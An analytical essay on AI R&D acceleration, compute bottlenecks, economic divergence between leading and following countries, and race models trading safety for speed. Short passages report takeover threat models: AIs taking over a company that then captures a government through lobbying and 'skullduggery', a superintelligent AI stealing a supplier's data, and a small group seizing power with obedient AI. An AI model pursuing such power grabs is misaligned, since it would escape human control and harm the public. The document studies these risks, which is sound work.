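AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers will at some point have little to do but wait for their turn. Epoch AI has made this objection, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers it with the help of a standard formula from economics:

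Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can't raise Y above 2^(−1/ρ).

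| ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, progress could reach at most six times today's speed and would slow down again as good ideas ran out.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a much higher ceiling:

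- Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. In an explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude.
- The estimates are about having more workers, and AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.
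- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- A company short of computing can look for methods that need less of it, and it has to find only one that works.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that reducing the computing power needed for small experiments doesn't help with those. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This reply is good but not conclusive, because total computing power also grew enormously in those ten years, and there is no record of what happens to AI research when the supply of chips stops growing.

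Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of chips would have little effect early in an explosion but could stop it later. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite this bottleneck at 10% to 40%, with an explosion defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with this estimate because it is for a weaker kind of explosion and comes from a model that omits the supply of computing for experiments.

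The bottleneck affects the contest between leader and follower as well as the overall speed. In the formula, the ceiling on the speed of progress rises in proportion to K, the computing available for research. If ρ is well below zero, a country with seven times as much research computing as its rival can eventually progress seven times as fast, even if it started behind. If ρ is close to zero, a head start in software matters more. Forethought likewise expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a broader explosion that includes chips and factories to spread power across many countries and industries.

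### Whether progress is already accelerating

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A rival whose loss was 0.022 higher than OpenAI's would have needed a year to reach OpenAI's existing level at the old pace, and would need about seven weeks at the new one. But if the rival stayed a full year behind, the gap in loss would now be about seven times as large as before.

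It's much less clear that AI caused the change. The LessWrong user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ideas, and then used the computing power it had built up. That would produce a steep drop, but only until the backlog ran out.

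Loss also fails to reflect much of the improvement in models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is clearly much better to people who have used both. The improvement came mostly from training after pretraining, including the training that produced reasoning models. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

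The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

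METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals don't yet know everything it knows.

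If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast, because capability also depends on training compute. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing hasn't changed, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

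Cotra's squaring step assumes ρ is zero. If ρ were −0.4, as in manufacturing, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take about 22 times the labour instead of nine times. So her estimate of ten depends on ρ, the same unknown that the forecast of an explosion depends on, and informal reports from staff are too rough to determine it.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also traces the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning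 models.

These two explanations have opposite implications for future progress. If a company sped up because it adopted reasoning training late, it gets one jump, which its rivals have already had, and then a faster but steady pace. If AI is causing the speedup, each better model could make the next one come sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the second view and notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. The first explanation is simpler and fits the public scores well. METR's conclusion about the cause rests on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, so it is hard for others to judge how much weight it deserves.

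Faster progress at Anthropic hasn't yet opened a wide gap, since OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week. One reason may be that companies sell their models, so a rival can use Anthropic's public model to write code and get part of the same speed-up, at least until Anthropic keeps a much better model for itself.

### A state or a company

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo about countries. The *Review* quotes him as saying that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He thought a company was unlikely to do the same.

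His reasons were mostly economic. To have more computing power than all its rivals combined, a company would need a large share of the world's spending, and he would call something that big a coalition of states rather than a project. A company that hoards its technology also gives up the revenue from selling it, so it can buy fewer chips than competitors that sell. Patient investors can cover the difference for a while. But if AI is making the whole economy boom, investors who could afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor three years later, unless their investments grow with the economy. A government can avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on a secret project.

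Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, with better technology and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than going to war with the United States. In most versions he had in mind, AIs that the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

If he is right, the world economy is the wrong comparison for a company's budget, because the company needs only enough of a lead to outmanoeuvre the people who run one powerful state. But AI can't easily make lobbying 100 times faster, because officials still have to read, meet and vote, and elections are held at the usual intervals. A company four months ahead might lose its lead before it had won over a single committee. The plan looks more feasible if officials already rely on the company's AI for advice, or if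 the company can keep its lead for several years.

Kokotajlo has since shifted his attention from decisive advantage to what he calls points of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. Such a point could come well before any company or AI is strong enough to defeat the rest of the world.

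## When economic growth makes a lead widen

Two countries with almost equally good AI can still grow apart economically if one of them uses its AI more or has more hardware to run it on. The richer country can then buy still more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models this process and uses the term in its title for a lead that reinforces itself in this way. A leader can have this advantage while its lead is still small, because the term describes the direction in which the gap is moving.

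### Three gaps that feed each other

The model has a leader bloc and a follower bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of AI technology (Δx), in deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does (Δz), and in hardware (Δh). Together with investment, these produce a gap in income per person (Δy). Every gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 is parity, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The yearly changes are:

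change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for a temporary head start, which begins to fade after 3 to 24 months. From then on, the outcome depends on the other numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
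| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much AI improves through wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve a technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. (This ρ is unrelated to the ρ in the formula for chip shortages.)

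The "min" and "max" terms account for scarce chips. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware constraint binds. The τ term then reduces deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it runs.

Sytsma assumes that AI can do every job a person can do and that its owners stay in control of it, so his model leaves out AI systems with aims of their own. He also worked out a version in which people remain useful, and found that the divergence could still happen, but its speed and size would change.

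### When the feedback is strong enough

A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. The simplest is self-improving AI, where λx is positive and better technology directly helps the leader pull further ahead.

A lead can also grow through deployment, even while rivals are copying the technology. Suppose the technology gap is 1. It adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, which loses a fraction |λz| of itself each year, so the deployment gap settles at ρ/|λz|. What the leader learns from that extra use adds βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|. So the lead grows if

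βρ > λxλz

If hardware binds, the leader has to buy chips before it can learn more. A technology lead raises income, and some of the income pays for hardware, which lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. The same reasoning gives a different condition for this reinvestment loop:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases, and it is easy to check each of them against both conditions.

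| Case | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Technology gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Depends on hardware |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | Widens |

The "stable gap" depends on hardware being scarce. If hardware were plentiful, a technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of 2.7. That would add 0.53 a year to the technology gap while copying removed only 0.15, so the lead would grow without limit. When hardware is scarce, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of only 0.5, which adds 0.10 a year, less than copying removes.

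Even then the gap closes very slowly. If investment responds quickly, the gap's half-life is about 32 years, so it looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. A follower in this position depends on the leader's chip shortage to catch up. The leader could make the gap widen by spending slightly more of its extra income on data centres, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065.

Scarce hardware also slows the feedback loop in AI development. The gap, measured as a logarithm, would double about every year with unlimited hardware, but only about every four and a half years once hardware is the constraint.

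### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody has good estimates for most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly.

In each combination, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged towards parity. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The 39% is for a three-month head start with slow investment, and the 62% is for a two-year head start with fast investment.

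The leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to go from equal income to 100 times the follower's income in 20 years. By then, if μ is at the top of its range, the leader spends ten times the follower's annual income on hardware each year.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changed the share of runs that diverged. In these equations, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows without limit or dies out, regardless of whether the lead starts at one day or two years.

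The remaining 16% to 38% of runs diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark. After 20 years, the leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because the gap was still widening, but few people would call a country dominant for being 30% richer.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving AI. Another 80 had the reinvestment loop without self-improving AI, and two had only deployment. A leader that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware, and after that its progress depends on how much it reinvests. Sytsma's own shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to a 100-fold gap with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

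### How much the assumptions decide

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws assume self-improving AI from the start. Given the other ranges, all of those runs must diverge. The percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as a forecast.

About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of those (1,942) reached a 100-fold gap. About 5% of the roughly 1,500 other runs (82) did. More than half of those 1,500 converged, and the rest diverged slowly.

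Readers can then put in their own estimate of how likely self-improving AI is:

| Chance that λx is positive | Chance of a 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

So the model gives fairly little support to the idea that ordinary economic feedback will make a lead overwhelming. It gives much more support to the idea that an enormous income gap is likely to follow if better AI keeps widening the technology gap by itself for many years.

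That condition is hard to meet. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, assuming that only the leader has automated its research and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals copy the leader. If two developers automated research within weeks of each other, the leader would have a much smaller advantage to build on. Sytsma also holds λx constant for 20 years, although a software intelligence explosion would presumably slow as it approached the limits of software. He notes that if copying intensified as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

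Sytsma also gives the leader a head start in everything. He never depicts a leader with better AI but less hardware or deployment than its rival. In the shorter article, however, he suggests that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

A simulation with different assumptions, in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), gives a similar result. The United States keeps a stable lead over China as long as AI assists workers. Once AI produces things independently, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China gradually narrows the gap and might overtake the United States. The country with the best model may therefore not be the one whose economic lead compounds.

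The model also has only two blocs, so the follower can't ally with third countries or get help from them. And it measures income, which is a poor guide to who can dominate whom. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on a country with nuclear weapons.

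### What a follower could do about it

To test whether a follower could still recover, Sytsma went back to the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap. He restarted each one from the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, this time with a new policy.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes its infrastructure harder to expand. In the model, this reduces the leader's technology feedback, learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms.

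| Policy | 100-fold gaps avoided, with self-improving AI | 100-fold gaps avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it.

Strong denial does poorly against self-improving AI largely because it lowers λx by only 0.06. In the self-improving runs, λx can be anywhere up to 0.50, so a cut of that size turns it negative in about 12% of the draws. A cut of 0.3 would do so in 60%. Nobody knows how large a cut is achievable, and the model can't be used to estimate it. The encouraging 92.8% is uncertain because it comes from only about 80 runs.

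Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about 25% of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, but far fewer if it began late. It fits the other runs less well, because in those runs strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

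It is also hard to see how the follower would carry out such a policy. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader could not do without, such as a step in chipmaking. Under today's export controls, it is the leader that restricts the follower.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A rival could also fall behind by adopting AI later, even without feedback from one gap to another. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models this for poor countries. In its central scenario, AI gradually raises growth in the richest economies from 2% to 18% a year, and poorer ones get the same boost ten years later. The delay eventually lowers the poorer countries' incomes by a factor of e^(BD), where B is the full boost to annual growth (0.16) and D is the delay in years (10). They end up almost five times poorer than if they had adopted AI at once.

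The same formula gives a much smaller gap for close rivals. If China adopted AI seven months after the United States, all else equal, it would be only about 10% poorer. For a seven-month delay to produce a 100-fold gap, output would have to double about once a month.

How the gap between rich and poor countries changes after the transition is also uncertain. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving wrote for general readers, describes several possibilities. The gap stops changing if growth stays high everywhere, closes if the boost is temporary or poor countries start growing faster than rich ones, and widens dramatically if growth keeps accelerating.

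In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, and the growth rate itself may keep rising. Davidson calls this superexponential growth.

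Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and rising output outweighs diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced explosive growth within six years.

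Davidson illustrates the effect on a lead with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs neither trade nor copy each other. One starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year at first, so the other, with 40%, grows by 2% at first.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
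| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 17 | 122 | 61 | 67% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc almost triples its output, but its share of the total still falls to 2%. The larger bloc's share rises by only seven percentage points in the first 17 years, then by 31 in the next 16. A follower that waited for clear evidence in the output figures could lose half the time it had to respond.

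The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson accepts that the smaller bloc would catch up once growth slowed, unless the larger one had used its lead to take something permanent. He suggests it could take the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

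Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 72%. But Britain's rise took 400 years and was only from 1% to 8%, so it is weak evidence that any country can reach a majority. On Davidson's figures, the United States and its main allies already produce about 50.5% of world output together, though they would fall below half if even Australia left.

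No country can make everything it needs, either. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and replacing its knowledge would take a long time. Davidson answers that a country with more than half of world output could survive a sudden break in trade. Even if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, that country would still have more than half of the total. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

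He takes the spread of technology more seriously. The leader has to invent things, while others can take its products apart and copy them. AI companies would also earn a lot by selling their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI might then show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots there. Each sale would make the American seller richer but lower the American share of future output.

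To prevent this, the government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a concerted effort like this, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies that excludes authoritarian countries. A small group could also seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, so that it no longer needs the consent of the companies that would lose the sales.

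### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo disagreed that stopping the spread of technology would take such an effort. He extended his earlier point about leaks and spying to products. People would take products apart at human speed, so copying a new one would still take months even if the leader's economy were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that leaks would become rarer, because AI systems would be doing the secret work and no human employee would know enough to give it away.

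Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying an invention has the finished product as a clue. He was assuming that both sides had powerful AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that one side had superintelligence and the other relied on people or much weaker AI.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower under agreements to restrain AI. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap each month. If the follower did no research of its own, its delay would settle at 1/δ months however fast the leader moved. With δ at one-seventh, the follower would stay seven months behind, and the capability gap would grow with the pace of progress, as Kokotajlo expects. But if progress and copying both became 100 times as fast, the gap would be no larger than before and the delay would shrink to about two days.

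The same question matters in Sytsma's model. If everything in it ran ten times as fast, including copying, both sides of βρ > λxλz would rise a hundredfold, so the cases that converge would still converge, only sooner. But if copying stayed at human speed, multiplying β and ρ each by just over 3.5 would make even the "scaling wall" case diverge, provided hardware was plentiful.

Davidson partly agreed with Kokotajlo. He estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. A country using the weaker AI might well copy the leader too slowly to keep up. But he expected the software explosion to end, after which others would soon have AI about as good. If building factories and robots then took many more years, they would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo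 expected the building to overlap with the software explosion, and thought the leader would use its superintelligence to slow its rivals down in the meantime.

So they differ mainly about how fast factories and robots can multiply compared with the length of the lead. If the United States has a quarter of the world's physical capital, as it does of output, it would need to triple that capital to match the rest of the world. Davidson also considers a single company that starts with $1 trillion of capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The table shows how long each would take to match the rest of the world if everyone else's capital didn't grow.

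| Time for physical capital to double | Lead the United States needs | Lead the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 19 months | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the present seven-month lead over China would be far too short, even for the United States. He later accepted that the relevant time is the end of the software explosion, when better AI might design robots that multiply much faster. He then rated a company's chances higher than he had at first, though he would still bet against it.

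One reason is that the company would need help from firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the company's rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could probably get round an uncooperative supplier by buying it, hiring away its staff or stealing its data. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because these firms already keep their most valuable knowledge on computers without an internet connection and in their employees' heads.

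## Whether followers give up, catch up or take more risk

A lead grows fastest if the follower stops trying. Economists have used models of patent races to study when followers give up. In these models, several firms pay for research, the first to finish gets the patent, and the others get nothing.

### When a small lead ends the race

Suppose two firms each gain one step a month and can see each other's progress. A firm one step behind would finish a month too late and get nothing for the money it spent on research, so it does better to quit at once. The leader can then work at whatever pace suits it. Economists call this preemption. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the winner of such a race often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

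A follower may quit even if it has a real chance of winning. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, which requires a way to jump ahead of the leader. Whether it can depends on the technology and on what the firms know about each other's progress.

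In this invented race, the follower's best choice changes as the gap grows. The prize is 100 and each month of research costs 10. A firm can work steadily, with a 50% chance of gaining one step, or gamble on a radical idea, with a 20% chance of gaining three. The leader needs one more step and works steadily. If both firms finish in the same month, they split the prize. The table gives the follower's expected profit from each choice, assuming it makes the best choices in later months.

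| Steps behind | Work steadily | Gamble | Quit | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 19.7 | 0 | Work steadily |
| 1 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0 | Gamble |
| 2 | −5.8 | 8.3 | 0 | Gamble |
| 3 | −7.9 | −6.3 | 0 | Quit |

A follower that is one or two steps behind should gamble, because the leader will probably finish before steady work can close the gap. If it is three steps behind, it should quit, because even a successful gamble would only bring it level with the leader.

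If a follower couldn't gamble on a jump, it would quit when it was just one step behind, because working steadily to the end would earn it 16.7 on average and cost 17.8. Being able to gamble keeps it in the race but makes it take more risk.

The leader's expected profit is 37 if the firms are level, 58 if the follower is gambling, and 80 if the follower has given up. The leader therefore has a strong reason to open a gap large enough to make the follower give up.

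*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) presents a later model that includes chance. In this model, the leader tries harder than the follower, so a lead tends to grow. Efforts rise as the gap between the firms narrows.

Secrecy can keep a follower in the race, because a lead it can't see doesn't discourage it. But secrecy also means rivals may do the same work twice. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) weigh this duplication against the harm from preemption. They also find that stronger patent rights don't necessarily make firms disclose more.

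All of these races end when someone wins, but in a 2001 model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, firms earn profits throughout and improve their products one step at a time. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can compete for the lead. Research effort is typically strongest when the firms are level, because a firm that gets one step ahead escapes a rival that was holding down its profits. Falling behind is less final in this model, since a follower that draws level can still earn money.

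### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, a careless winner can cause a disaster for everybody, whereas patent races don't usually endanger anyone.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

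A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. To win instead, it has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if

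s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake it, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

In this model, when the enmity between teams (e) is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance that the AI works and a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the same lead gives a 60% chance that it works. Two teams that are level take no precautions at all. A large lead is good for everyone in the model because the leader can use it to take more precautions.

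Only the top two teams matter directly, so adding a sixth team far behind the others would change nothing. But with n teams the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so the second team is usually closer to the first when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. In both cases s is capped at 1. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

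| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capability is known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams can't tell whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have less to gain from cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capabilities, the danger comes from weak teams, though a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If all teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races.

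Adding teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### What changes if the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by g, it wins with probability

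1/(1 + exp(−mg))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 98% if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. The 2013 conclusion that information makes a race more dangerous therefore comes partly from leaving out luck.

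Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to believe a race is decisive when progress looks fast and certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent far more to speed up the work and later went ahead with the first test, even though physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

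Their examples of hidden and visible gaps come from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The Americans believed they were behind and built faster, though the boast could have persuaded them to give up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, made a small Soviet lead in space visible. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

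These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to illustrate a large hidden gap and the space race to illustrate a small visible one. The two races involved the same countries at the same time, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of a Soviet intercontinental missile, so it's hard to be sure that the difference in information explains what the United States did.

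### When the follower is dangerous too

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. The follower takes even more risk than the leader, but this has no effect because the follower never builds its AI. With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 33% and the follower's is 3%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. If both states' safety counted equally in this example, and neither changed its behaviour, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 33% to 18%. But they would probably become less careful, since each would get only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies train and release powerful models whether or not they are ahead.

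*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 version of this work, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may prefer a dangerous gamble to certain defeat, much like the follower two steps behind in the small race above.

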